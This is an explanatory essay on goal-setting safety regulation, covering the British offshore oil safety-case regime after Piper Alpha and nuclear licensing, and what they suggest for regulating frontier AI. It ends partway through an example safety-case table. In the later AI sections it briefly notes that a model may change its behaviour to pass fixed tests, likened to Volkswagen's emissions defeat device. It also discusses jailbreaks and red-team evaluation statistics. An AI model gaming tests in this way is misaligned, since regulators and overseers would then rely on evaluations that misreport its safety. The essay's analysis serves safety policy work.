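# Goal-setting regulation and safety cases: from North Sea oil and nuclear power to frontier AI

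## How goal-setting regulation works in offshore oil and nuclear power

Goal-setting regulation, or goal-based regulation, is law that sets the safety outcome a company must achieve and lets the company choose how to achieve it. Prescriptive regulation instead specifies the equipment, tests or procedures the company must use. For example, a prescriptive rule on fire safety might require an oil platform to have two fire pumps of a stated capacity and to test them every month. A goal-setting rule would require the operator to protect everyone on board from fire so far as is reasonably practicable. The operator could do this by installing pumps or blast walls, or by putting the living quarters further from the gas plant.

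An inspector can check the pump rule by counting pumps, but checking the goal is harder. In the most hazardous industries, the law therefore also requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in stated conditions. The duty holder is the company that must achieve the goal and show that it has done so. The operation may not start or continue without acceptance, which is the regulator's decision that the safety case is adequate. Britain regulates offshore oil and gas this way, and its nuclear licensing works on the same principle. Policy researchers have proposed similar arrangements for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most capable in existence.

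Britain regulated offshore safety through detailed rules before it adopted goal-setting. Paterson (2011), in *The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore*, traces the change back to the drilling rig Sea Gem, which sank in 1965, killing thirteen people. The inquiry recommended a detailed statutory code, and Parliament passed an act in 1971 to allow one. Officials took until 1980 to finish eleven sets of regulations. The set on well control came last, when some of the largest fields had already been producing for years.

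Onshore, policy was moving away from detailed rules. A committee under Lord Robens concluded in 1972 that such rules had produced too much law and had left people thinking of safety as the government's job. The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 therefore put broad duties on employers and created a single regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). The two approaches were combined awkwardly in the North Sea, where the Department of Energy enforced both the detailed offshore rules and parts of the 1974 Act. The same department also granted the licences to explore and produce.

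### Piper Alpha and the Cullen report

Occidental Petroleum operated Piper Alpha, a production platform about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen. The platform had two pumps for condensate, the light liquid that separates from natural gas. On 6 July 1988 the day shift removed a safety valve from one of them and closed the open pipe with a hand-tightened metal disc. A permit to work, the form that authorises a maintenance job and keeps the equipment out of use until the job is over, should have warned the next crew. Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety* reports the inquiry's finding that the permit system and communication at the change of shift both failed. When the other pump stopped that evening, the night crew started the one under maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded at about ten o'clock.

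The explosion disabled the fire controls and other emergency systems. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil and gas into pipelines they shared with Piper Alpha, which fed the fires. The disaster killed 167 men. Much of the evidence could not be recovered, so the sequence of events is partly a reconstruction.

Lord Cullen, a senior Scottish judge, led the public inquiry, and the government published the report on 12 November 1990. The energy secretary, John Wakeham, gives its central finding about regulation in Hansard (1990), the record of parliamentary debates: there had been too little auditing of how Occidental managed safety. Inspectors had visited Piper Alpha regularly and found faults, and the department had successfully prosecuted Occidental over some of them. The permit-to-work system had already broken down in an earlier accident, for which Occidental was prosecuted and fined,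 but the punishment did not fix the system, and it broke down again in 1988.

Wakeham told the Commons that Cullen had not questioned the inspections in their own terms. That was a generous reading, since Paterson quotes Cullen calling them "superficial to the point of being of little use" as a test of safety. The opposition spokesman Frank Dobson told Wakeham that eight field inspectors had covered 217 installations. But Cullen found no evidence that the department had put production before safety.

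The report made 106 recommendations, and the government accepted all of them. Under them, operators would have to write safety cases, and new regulations would mostly set goals, though Cullen expected some detailed prescription to remain necessary. Oversight would move from the Department of Energy to HSE, which set up an Offshore Safety Division in April 1991 with about 100 staff. A year later the division had 226 staff, including 108 inspectors, and the government planned to raise its yearly budget from £13 million to £35 million by 1994/95.

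The Safety Case Regulations followed in November 1992 and took effect on 31 May 1993. Later goal-setting regulations beneath them covered management; fire, explosion and emergency response; and design and construction. The design and construction regulations came into force in June 1996. Operators of existing installations could keep running them without an accepted safety case until 30 November 1995, provided they had submitted one. *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (Baily, 1996) dates the regime's full implementation to that month.

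### The offshore procedure, step by step

The 1974 Act obliges employers to keep people safe so far as is reasonably practicable, and the 1992 regulations obliged the operator or owner of each offshore installation to prepare a safety case for it. The duty holder identifies every hazard that could cause a major accident and evaluates the risk. Where necessary, it uses quantified risk assessment, which estimates how often an accident would happen and how many people it would kill. Barrell, the head of the Offshore Safety Division, warned in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (1992) against using the technique mechanically or as a substitute for engineering judgement.

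Next the duty holder writes the case. Under the 1992 regulations it had to demonstrate four things:

- its management system was adequate to ensure compliance with safety law;
- it had adequate arrangements for auditing that system;
- it had identified all the hazards that could cause a major accident;
- it had evaluated the risks, and had taken or would take measures to reduce them to the lowest level reasonably practicable.

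The safety case also had to cover how people would survive if prevention failed, through a temporary refuge on the installation and then evacuation, escape and rescue. A small platform that is usually unstaffed does not need the same refuge as Piper Alpha, so the duty holder decides what to provide and has to convince HSE that it is enough. Barrell held that minimum standards would still apply, rejecting the inference by some in the industry that everything was open to negotiation.

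The duty holder submits the case a set period in advance, so HSE has time to assess and discuss it before anyone makes a decision that is hard to reverse. If the case is inadequate, HSE explains the deficiencies and can ask for a revised or additional submission.

HSE must then accept the safety case, a requirement that some in the industry resisted because onshore chemical plants didn't face it. Barrell replied that an onshore plant's report only had to supply certain information, whereas an offshore safety case had to demonstrate that the safety arrangements were adequate. It would make little sense for a regulator to demand a demonstration and then decline to say whether it had succeeded. By the 1995 deadline, HSE had accepted 225 cases for existing installations. It refused none, but Baily reports that it accepted many only after operators had committed to major improvement programmes,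 so the number of refusals is a poor measure of how hard HSE pressed them. It is harder to tell whether operators delivered the improvements after acceptance, which Baily lists among the regime's unfinished work.

The accepted safety case is binding once the installation is operating, and it is an offence to operate without one or to depart from it. This matters because practice drifts from the case. Consultants and onshore project teams wrote many of the first cases, and offshore crews found them hard to relate to their daily work. By 1996, HSE inspectors had already used their legal powers to make an operator keep a commitment in its case about passing on essential hazard information.

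During operation, the duty holder has people independent of line management audit whether its safety system works and whether the system's own standards are still good enough. HSE reviews these audits and carries out others itself. Auditing is the part of the regime that most directly addresses the failure Cullen found on Piper Alpha.

The last step is revision, which in practice is ongoing. The 1992 regulations required the duty holder to revise the case as often as necessary, to seek fresh acceptance for any material change, and to resubmit the whole case every three years. HSE came to think that each resubmission was yielding less than the one before, so new regulations in 2005 replaced resubmission with a thorough review every five years. They also required operators to summarise in the case how they had consulted the workforce. Paterson reports that HSE inspections of around a hundred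 installations in the 2000s found serious weaknesses in maintenance, so the safety case did not always match the condition of the plant.

A safety case regime puts the burden of proof on the duty holder, which has to show that it has found the hazards and taken all reasonably practicable measures against them. If the evidence is missing, HSE can withhold acceptance without having to prove that the installation is dangerous. Under a purely prescriptive regime, by contrast, a company may carry on until an inspector finds a breach, and it commits no offence by failing to control a hazard that no rule mentions.

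### Nuclear site licensing

In the nuclear industry, the regulator sets many of its goals through the site licence. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 forbids anyone to install or operate a reactor, or certain other kinds of nuclear plant, without a site licence. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the statutory regulator since 2014, grants the licence and must attach the conditions it considers necessary or desirable for safety. A licence typically carries 36 standard conditions, most of them goal-setting, according to ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026).

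Three of the conditions govern safety cases. Condition 14 requires the licensee, who is the duty holder here, to have adequate arrangements for producing and assessing them. An applicant must have those arrangements fully developed when it enters the licensing process. Condition 23 requires the licensee to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and to identify in it the conditions and limits that safety depends on. These become rules for the people running the plant. Condition 15 requires periodic reviews, which must cover things such as ageing equipment, new research and accidents elsewhere.

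The timing differs from the offshore model. ONR can grant a licence well before construction and then control the project in stages. The licensee typically needs a full pre-construction safety report before it pours the first structural concrete that matters for nuclear safety, and ONR can set hold points that the licensee may not pass without ONR's consent. ONR assesses the licensee's organisation as well as the plant. A licensee may hire contractors, but it must keep enough in-house expertise to specify, supervise and judge their work, and it cannot delegate its responsibility for safety.

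Inspectors use ONR's Safety Assessment Principles to judge whether a safety case is adequate. ONR issued a new edition, *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), for consultation. In this draft, a safety case consists of claims, the arguments that support them, and the evidence behind those arguments. Most of the principles are guidance without legal force. A licensee may argue its case differently if it can show equivalent safety. ONR expects the licensee to admit where knowledge is uncertain and to make cautious assumptions there. Under the draft, the owner of a safety case written partly with AI must check that the output is fit for its purpose and tell readers where AI had a substantial influence. ONR also warns that producing a safety case does not by itself make an installation safe. A Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan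 in 2006.

For most types of risk, the 2026 draft sets a basic safety level, above which ONR regards the risk as unacceptable, and a much lower regulatory focus level, below which inspectors should not press for improvements. For an individual's risk of death from accidents at the site, the two levels are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million a year. The lower figure used to be a "basic safety objective", and ONR's guidance of October 2025 still described it as an aim for new facilities where reasonably practicable. The draft now tells inspectors not to treat it as a target.

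Nuclear law also still contains some prescriptive rules. The Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017 set fixed limits on the dose a person may receive and require employers to restrict exposure further so far as is reasonably practicable. The wider regime may change, since the government is considering the Nuclear Regulatory Task Force's November 2025 recommendations.

### ALARP and a worked example

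The central duty in both industries is to reduce risk "so far as is reasonably practicable". Regulators usually express this as reducing risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The duty holder must keep reducing risk until the sacrifice required by further measures would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. The test comes from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, which weighs the risk against the money, time or trouble needed to avert it. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that the test is deliberately weighted towards safety, because the duty holder is presumed to adopt a measure unless it can show gross disproportion. ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* adds that a company's ability to pay is irrelevant.

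Most decisions need no arithmetic, because inspectors compare the company's controls with recognised good practice. For a new technology or a complex hazard there may be no good practice to copy, and then a cost-benefit analysis can help. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a pipeline operators' summary of HSE's view, puts the test as a ratio. A company can treat a measure as not worth doing only if

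cost ÷ benefit > disproportion factor.

No statute or court has fixed the factor. In 1987, HSE told the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station that, as a rule of thumb, the factor would be up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. HSE insists that inspectors judge each case separately.

The following example is illustrative. A platform has a yearly chance of 2 in 10,000 of a fire that would kill 100 people. A proposed measure would halve that chance over the 25 years the platform has left, so it removes a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year. The expected number of lives saved is

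0.0001 × 100 × 25 = 0.25.

To compare this with a cost, the analyst needs the official value of preventing a death. The Department for Transport's figure was £1.14 million in 2000 prices (Hansard, 2002), which makes the benefit £285,000. The value rises with prices and incomes, so a real analysis should use the latest one from the department's *TAG data book*. The table below doubles the 2000 figure as a rough allowance for the increase. It also shows the effect of discounting, which gives less weight to benefits that arrive later. HSE's effective rate for safety benefits is 1.5% a year, which reduces the 0.25 lives to about 0.21.

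| Value of preventing a death | Benefit over 25 years | Cost ÷ benefit, £1 million measure | Cost ÷ benefit, £20 million measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1.14 million, no discounting | £285,000 | 3.5 | 70 |
| £1.14 million, discounted | £236,000 | 4.2 | 85 |
| £2.28 million, no discounting | £570,000 | 1.8 | 35 |
| £2.28 million, discounted | £472,000 | 2.1 | 42 |

If only lives are counted, the £1 million measure is a borderline case, with ratios of cost to benefit on either side of the factor of 3 for workers. But HSE expects companies to spend more relative to the benefit when an accident would be severe, and it deducts from the cost whatever the measure saves the company. If the fire would also destroy a platform worth £400 million, the measure saves the company an expected £1 million over the 25 years (0.0001 × 25 × £400 million). That saving covers the whole cost even without counting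 lives, so HSE would probably require the measure. In its guidance, HSE similarly calls spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people "obviously proportionate", although it does not state how likely the explosion is.

The £20 million measure costs between 35 and 85 times its benefit, and deducting £1 million hardly changes that. The operator could probably decline the measure, but it would still have to look for a cheaper one that achieved part of the risk reduction. If HSE already recognised the measure as good practice for such platforms, the operator could not use this calculation to avoid it.

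The same numbers would produce a different outcome on a nuclear site. For accidents whose radiation would kill 100 or more people, ONR's 2026 draft sets the basic safety level at 1 in 100,000 a year for the whole site. A risk of 2 in 10,000 is twenty times that, and halving it would still leave it ten times too high. Cost-benefit analysis cannot justify a risk above the basic safety level. The licensee could keep operating only if it showed that no further reduction was reasonably practicable in the short term, and inspectors would want a plan to reduce the risk as soon as possible. Otherwise ONR would consider shutting the plant.

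## Choosing between goals and detailed rules for frontier AI

The argument for regulating frontier AI through goals and safety cases depends partly on whether this approach made oil platforms safer. The main early evidence is the Health and Safety Executive's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), which brought together five studies from the regime's first two years. Aberdeen University ran three of them, interviewing 78 managers at 25 companies, asking 21 of those companies what compliance had cost, and surveying 1,102 workers on their way offshore. HSE's Offshore Safety Division did the other two from its own assessment records.

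In thirteen safety cases, duty holders estimated risk before and after planned improvements. By their own estimates, expected deaths across the thirteen installations would fall from 4 a year to 1.19, a cut of about 70%, if they finished the planned work. Three old platforms accounted for 82% of the reduction. HSE thought the thirteen reasonably representative by age and type, though it could choose only among cases that contained enough figures.

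HSE's assessment records are better evidence that its reviews led to changes. By the end of March 1995, HSE had sent companies 13 notes raising an issue they had to resolve before it would accept their safety cases, and 575 raising an issue that might prevent acceptance. Companies installed or modified equipment, redid hazard analyses and improved the fire protection of escape routes.

Managers mostly supported the regime, though many complained about paperwork. Nine of the 21 companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, while ten of the other twelve mainly credited the Cullen report. Among workers, 72% said the need for an accepted safety case made them more confident about how their company managed risk. However, nearly a quarter thought a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE to the company, so the workers' confidence is weak evidence about the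 quality of the cases.

The researchers estimated that compliance had cost £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of 1995, or roughly £5 million to £6 million for each of the 225 existing installations whose cases HSE accepted. The total was near the bottom of the range HSE had forecast. HSE had also forecast benefits of £2.6 billion to £4.6 billion over fifteen years, but companies could so far quantify very little of that.

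None of this evidence isolates the effect of the regulations, as the Health and Safety Executive acknowledged. Companies had begun spending on safety straight after Piper Alpha, some in anticipation of the new law. Other legislation and business pressures were also changing their practices at the same time. The regulations covered every installation, so there was no group without safety cases to compare them with.

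Later accident figures cannot settle the matter either. Britain has had no platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since 1988, but such disasters are too rare for this to prove much. Smallman (1994), in *Offshore Safety Management Systems*, noted that major disasters had pushed up the North Sea's fatality figures even though safety there was normally of a high standard. If 225 installations each had the same risk as the platform in the worked example above, a yearly chance of 2 in 10,000 of a fire that kills 100 people, the chance of thirty years without such a fire would be about 26%. If safety cases halved the risk, it would be about 51%, only about twice as likely. Technology and the number of people offshore also change over such a period. Minor injuries are common enough to provide useful statistics, but many of them come from everyday hazards that safety cases do not address.

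*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) found little empirical evidence that safety cases work in any industry, although practitioners mostly consider them effective. Critics say safety cases are very hard to write or review well, so a poor one can give false assurance.

### How goals hardened into rules in the nuclear industry

The most detailed recent criticism of goal-setting comes from the nuclear industry. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), a taskforce's report to the prime minister on civil and defence nuclear regulation, calls Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects and says regulation is partly responsible. It argues that companies and inspectors focus on the "as low as" part of "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) and neglect the "reasonably practicable" part.

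Companies treat ONR's guidance for inspectors as a list of requirements because following it seems the easiest way to get approval. The newest plant then becomes the example of good practice for the next one, so the standard keeps rising without any new evidence of danger.

One of the review's examples is the Advanced Boiling Water Reactor, a proven design that Hitachi-GE submitted for assessment in Britain. Some inspectors objected to the position of its spent fuel pool, citing a 30 cm limit on lifting at Sizewell B, a plant with a fundamentally different design. One of the alternatives would have needed a 230-metre ramp structure. ONR eventually accepted the original design, after the dispute had taken considerable time and money.

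Numerical targets can have the same effect. ONR derived its lower benchmark for the radiation dose to a person living off the site from two figures: a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death, and an assumed 5% risk of death per sievert of radiation. The calculation is

0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts a year.

The average person in Britain receives about 2.7 millisieverts of radiation a year, almost all from natural background sources and medical procedures. Fingleton found that companies and inspectors treated the benchmark as a target. ONR's 2026 draft principles address this complaint.

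Companies also restrict themselves by guessing what the regulator wants. One company told the taskforce it had rejected modular manufacturing, which could have saved substantial time and money, partly because it thought the regulator would dislike the idea, but the regulator said nobody had asked. The Atomic Weapons Establishment, by contrast, argued for less demanding earthquake protection at a new facility and saved about £94 million and nine months.

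The taskforce was asked to speed up nuclear projects, and it did not publish the evidence behind its case studies. It also blames weak financial incentives, a shortage of skilled staff and overlapping regulators, so goal-setting does not account for all of the extra cost. The taskforce recommends guidance that leaves companies more freedom, shorter safety cases that operators actually use, and a government decision on how much risk is tolerable. It does not recommend a return to prescription.

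The UK government had already acknowledged part of the problem in *Ways of Working* (2025), which it wrote with regulators and the industry. The paper reports that companies find it hard to decide when "enough evidence is enough". In March 2026, the government promised in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) to implement the review by the end of 2027, subject to parliamentary time. It plans concise safety cases and an expert panel to define tolerable risk for the sector. Fingleton wanted the law to replace the test of gross disproportion with one of proportionality, but the government intends to keep the phrase "grossly disproportionate" and define it. That August, a commentary by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026), judged that ONR had begun revising its guidance but had made no radical change so far.

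An AI regulator would begin with hardly any established good practice. The first safety cases it accepted would probably become the standard for later ones, whether or not they were good enough.

### Whether the conditions for goal-setting hold in AI

Buhl and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety cases suit the highest-risk AI systems. They listed the conditions under which this approach works better than specific rules, and concluded that conditions in the frontier AI industry favour it. The industry has changed a great deal since then.

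Safety cases have an advantage when experts cannot say precisely which actions would make a risk acceptable. Experts still cannot do this for the central problem in AI, which is how to stop a very capable model from causing harm, whether at a user's request or through its own actions. They can be more precise about narrower problems, and Buhl and colleagues would accept specific rules for better-understood risks and for some safeguards.

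Detailed rules also work badly when they go out of date faster than governments can change them. British officials took nine years to finish eleven sets of offshore regulations, and AI changes far faster than drilling did. In 2024 most people used frontier models as chatbots. By late 2026 the same developers were also offering agents that can finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. A testing rule written for chatbots would have missed much of what makes agents risky. Frontier AI clearly meets this condition, although the nuclear experience shows that guidance under a goal-setting law can also be hard to change.

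Developers still know much more about their models than regulators do, since they train them and test the strongest ones before outsiders see them. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes to narrow the gap. Oil operators in 1992 also knew their own platforms better than HSE did, but engineers on both sides understood how gas burns, whereas even AI developers do not understand in detail why their models behave as they do.

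Buhl and colleagues rated it only "possible" that frontier AI poses high risk, because experts disagreed. It is now easier to accept that AI poses a high risk of cyber-attacks, given how much software work models can do unaided. Experts still disagree about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, such as the paper's example of tens of thousands of deaths.

The remaining conditions are that the law covers few developers and that they can afford to comply. The leading developers can, because a safety case costing several million pounds, as in the offshore industry, would be a small expense compared with training a frontier model. Delay would hurt them more than the expense, because their competitors release new models every few months.

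Buhl and colleagues warned that the number of developers may not stay small. Chinese companies now publish downloadable models that trail the leaders by months, and a national regulator has little power over a foreign developer whose model anyone can download. If smaller companies develop dangerously capable models, the regulatory burden will also fall on firms less able to bear it. Managers in the offshore oil industry thought the paperwork was a particular problem for smaller companies.

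Safety cases have drawbacks even where all the conditions hold. Anyone can read a rule, but a safety case may be long, technical and partly secret, which makes it difficult for outsiders to check the regulator's judgement. Inspectors may treat similar cases differently. Each case also needs its own review, so enforcement costs more, although setting up the regime may cost less than writing a full set of rules. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators make the process more transparent by publishing guidance on how they review cases, explaining individual decisions or submitting to audits. Such guidance needs care, because nuclear companies turned the guidance they were given into a checklist.

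### When nobody can write a good rule or a good case

If regulators cannot yet write good rules, developers may be unable to write good safety cases either, depending on why the rules are hard to write. Oil platforms differ too much for one rule to suit them all, but the engineers on each can work out what it needs, so a safety case solves the problem. A safety case also helps if the only difficulty is that lawmaking is slow. But if nobody knows which measures would make a model safe, requiring a safety case from the developer will not supply that knowledge.

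Buhl and colleagues judge that rules for frontier AI are hard to specify because the systems are new, change rapidly, vary in design and are poorly understood. The first three reasons favour safety cases, but poor understanding undermines a safety case as much as a rule.

The paper acknowledges elsewhere that nobody yet knows how to give reliable assurance about models with seriously dangerous capabilities, although developers can already make reasonable arguments that a model is too weak to cause catastrophic harm. It argues that a developer who cannot produce an adequate safety case should not deploy the model.

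On that view, a safety case regime for the most dangerous models would mainly be a way to withhold approval from them until the science improves, and it would work only if the regulator did withhold it. HSE avoided refusing any existing installation by 1995 because operators could commit to improvements, but an AI developer may have no known improvement to offer. A government could achieve the same result with a simple rule forbidding deployment above a stated level of capability. But a safety case regime gives developers a way to win approval, and so a reason to pay for the research that would make approval possible.

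### Starting with principles and adding rules

A regulator can set goals for some things and detailed rules for others. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) places requirements on a spectrum from specific rules to broad principles. It recommends choosing the level of detail separately for each requirement, and deciding whether that requirement belongs in legislation, regulation or voluntary standards.

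They apply this to nine safety practices. They think regulators can already specify which categories of information developers must report about their models. For preventing misuse, they prefer an objective, such as a given level of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards). The best techniques keep changing, so a rule that named one could soon require an inferior method. They would also keep requirements on training data abstract for now, because researchers do not fully understand which risks a dataset can create.

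Under their proposal, the law would at first require developers to follow broad principles, such as reducing risk to an acceptable level. Regulators and independent experts would closely monitor how developers did so, and some officials might work permanently in the developers' offices. Governments would urgently build the expertise this requires. As good practice emerged, regulators would turn more of the principles into rules. Buhl and colleagues propose something similar: regulators would learn good practices from safety cases at the frontier, then require them of later systems with similar capabilities.

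The plan assumes, as Schuett and colleagues explicitly state, that regulators can judge a developer's safety practices more easily than they can specify them. Britain's nuclear industry gives some reason to doubt this. According to Fingleton, after decades of experience, regulators there were often willing to say that something was not good enough but unwilling to say what would be.

Rules also tend to accumulate even when nobody plans it. By 1995, offshore managers feared that new regulations and codes of practice under the safety case regime were bringing back prescriptive rules. In the nuclear industry, guidance came to work as rules without any decision by Parliament. Schuett and colleagues would at least make the change from principles to rules deliberately. A law could support this by setting dates for reviewing each principle and naming who may turn it into a rule.

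Vague goals may, however, favour the side with more lawyers and information, which in AI is usually the developer. Even long-established goals leave room for legal argument. Fingleton reports that Lord Mance, in the Supreme Court, called gross disproportion "an unjustified gloss" on the statute, and that people still disagree about whether the comment is binding. A wealthy developer could spend years contesting what "acceptable risk" means, or send the regulator more material than its staff could read.

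In the nuclear industry, vague standards have mostly worked against the companies, which rarely challenged the regulator because they feared delay and damage to their reputations. If an operation cannot start without approval, uncertainty about the standard hurts the applicant. AI developers would probably challenge the regulator more, since competition gives them stronger reasons to hurry than Britain's near-monopoly nuclear companies have, but they would still need its approval.

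Detailed rules also leave wealthy companies with an advantage. Buhl and colleagues suggest that industry may find it easier to lobby over how rules are written than over how a safety case is reviewed. Companies can also satisfy the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose, as Volkswagen did when it fitted diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests. Fixed tests are a particular weakness in AI, because a model may itself change its behaviour to pass. Schuett and colleagues would reduce developers' information advantage by giving regulators investigative powers and requiring developers to share what they know.

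These replies are much weaker if the regulator cannot withhold approval. Schuett and colleagues leave open whether enforcement should come before deployment, through licences or safety cases, or afterwards, through fines and liability. If it came only afterwards, the regulator would have to prove that a developer had fallen short of a standard nobody had defined, and the developer would have better information. Even crude rules would then probably protect the public better than a broad goal.

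## Setting the safety goal and arguing that a model meets it

A safety goal can be a broad duty, like the one in Britain's 1974 Act, or a number. A broad duty for frontier AI would forbid developers from releasing a model that poses unacceptable risk, and leave the regulator to judge what is unacceptable. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) chose a broad goal because they thought a number would imply more precision than anyone can yet achieve. They admit that their goal leaves a lot of room for interpretation. A developer that has just paid for a large training run will tend to interpret it in a way that allows release.

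A numerical limit sets how much risk is acceptable before anyone has assessed a particular model. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that a regulator can also apply the same limit to cyber-attacks and biological weapons, so that companies do not spend heavily on one danger and neglect another that is just as bad. But the risk is hard to estimate because there is little data from past AI accidents, and the relevant information is split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. A limit also gives developers a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate experts about separate steps of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, instead of asking anyone to estimate the total risk.

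Many industries use two risk limits, as ONR does for nuclear sites. A risk above the upper limit is unacceptable, however much it would cost to reduce. Below the lower limit, the company doesn't have to do more, and between the two, ALARP's test of gross disproportion applies. The middle band keeps companies working on risks that are tolerable but not negligible.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) suggests that ALARP also helps with existential catastrophe, which is so severe that even a tiny probability seems too high. But if a harm counts as infinitely bad, no measure that reduces its risk can cost grossly more than it is worth, so the developer could never stop adding measures. ALARP therefore helps only once someone has put a finite value on the harm.

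Developers mostly use capability thresholds instead. These are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer's safety framework (its company-wide policy on severe risks) requires stronger safeguards. Testers can measure ability more reliably than risk, but risk also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it, and how good their targets' defences are.

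Koessler and colleagues would combine the two approaches. A regulator or company would set a risk limit, work out how a model could cause that much harm, and place the capability threshold where the estimated risk reaches the limit. Release decisions would then depend mainly on the threshold. This is probably the best arrangement for now, because experts can debate the uncertain risk estimate when they set the threshold, before a product launch depends on it.

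The regulator should set the limit, because the people who would die in an AI-enabled attack have no say in a company's safety framework. Koessler and colleagues likewise call regulators the most legitimate actors to set it. Goal-setting regulation already lets the duty holder choose the means, so letting it choose the goal as well would leave little regulation.

Whoever sets the limit must also define what it covers. A limit on harm within a year fits business planning, but a biological weapon may take several years to develop. The limit might apply to each model or to all models together. If 50 models each carry a yearly risk of 1 in 10 million, their combined risk is about 1 in 200,000. The regulator must also decide whether to count all the risk a model poses or only what it adds to the risk from competitors' models. Counting only the added risk lets each company excuse its own recklessness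 by pointing to the others.

### Why testing is not enough

As an example of a numerical goal, Buhl and colleagues consider a model's risk unacceptable if its yearly probability of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is 1 in 10 million or higher. Regulators in other fields have set very different limits for accidents of this size. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the British limits for transporting dangerous substances were 1 in 10,000 a year for unacceptable risk and 1 in a million for acceptable risk. The corresponding Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels were 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion. The illustrative AI limit is a thousand times stricter than the British limit for unacceptable risk and a hundred times looser than the Swiss one.

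Suppose a developer tried to show by testing alone that its model met this limit. If an event has probability p each year, the chance of seeing none in n independent years is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true probability is below p, that chance must be no more than 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3 ÷ p.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Here it gives

n ≈ 3 ÷ 0.0000001 = 30 million system-years.

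A system-year is a year of the whole deployment, with all its users. The developer would need 30 million system-years without such an event, in conditions that matched real use. It could run simulations in parallel to save time, but they would have to include realistic attackers and defences.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies similar arithmetic to benchmarks, in which testers send a model a set of harmful prompts and count the bad answers. If an unsafe model would fail on 1% of prompts, 299 prompts without a failure give 95% confidence that the model's failure rate is below that level. For failure rates below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 prompts without a failure cannot halve the odds that the model fails at a given rate rather than half that rate.

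Better statistical methods help only a little. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a way to decide when to stop testing by keeping a running upper bound on the probability of a failure that testers have not yet seen. The bound assumes that inputs arrive at random from a fixed distribution, so it does not cover attackers, who choose their inputs deliberately.

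Other industries also set limits that they cannot test. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, which *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes as a target for the safety argument rather than a measured achievement. Nuclear engineers calculate very low figures from records of how often pumps and valves fail and physical models of what happens to the fuel when cooling stops. If two independent pumps each fail once in 1,000 demands, they should fail together once in a million. The engineers then add an allowance for events such as a flood that could disable both.

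This method works less well for software, even in a nuclear plant. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, report that the protection system of a proposed British reactor was to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a requirement 100 times stricter than Sizewell B's. They had concluded two decades earlier that testing and good engineering practice, even together, often fell several orders of magnitude short of proving such figures, and they still thought so. They suggest, as one alternative, that society openly accept a less strict requirement as a political decision about risk.

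A frontier model has no parts with known failure rates, and nobody can predict its behaviour from physical laws. But a developer can break the route to disaster into steps and estimate each one. As an invented example, suppose that one group a year tries to use a model for a mass-casualty attack. It gets past the safeguards 1 time in 1,000, the model's help then gives it a workable plan 1 time in 100, and such a plan kills 1,000 people 1 time in 100. The yearly risk is

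1 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001,

which is exactly the illustrative limit. Testers could check the figure for the safeguards with about 3,000 realistic attempts, if all of them failed. The other figures would have to come from intelligence agencies, experiments with volunteers and expert judgement. If the last two were 1 in 10 instead of 1 in 100, the risk would be a hundred times the limit. They may well be higher than average for a group skilled enough to beat the safeguards.

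Tests that better distinguish safe models from unsafe ones would also help. Kaur imagines a red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. It would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time, so one failed attempt would cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine. An ordinary benchmark might need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence. Those percentages are hypothetical, and a regulator would need the real ones. The closest equivalent to the nuclear engineer's physics would be an understanding of how a model works internally, which developers do not yet have.

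### An example safety case and where it breaks

A safety case has four parts: scope, objective, argument and evidence. The simplest argument that an AI model is safe, called an inability argument, is that the model is not capable enough to cause the harm in question. The example below concerns cyber-attacks and draws on work by Goemans and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues.

| Part | Content |
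|---|---|
| Scope | The model runs only on the developer's servers, and anyone with an account can use it. The case allows for a year of expected improvements in prompts and tools, and for some further training. Beyond that, the developer must write a new case. |
| Objective | Releasing the model creates no unacceptable risk of cyber-attacks. |
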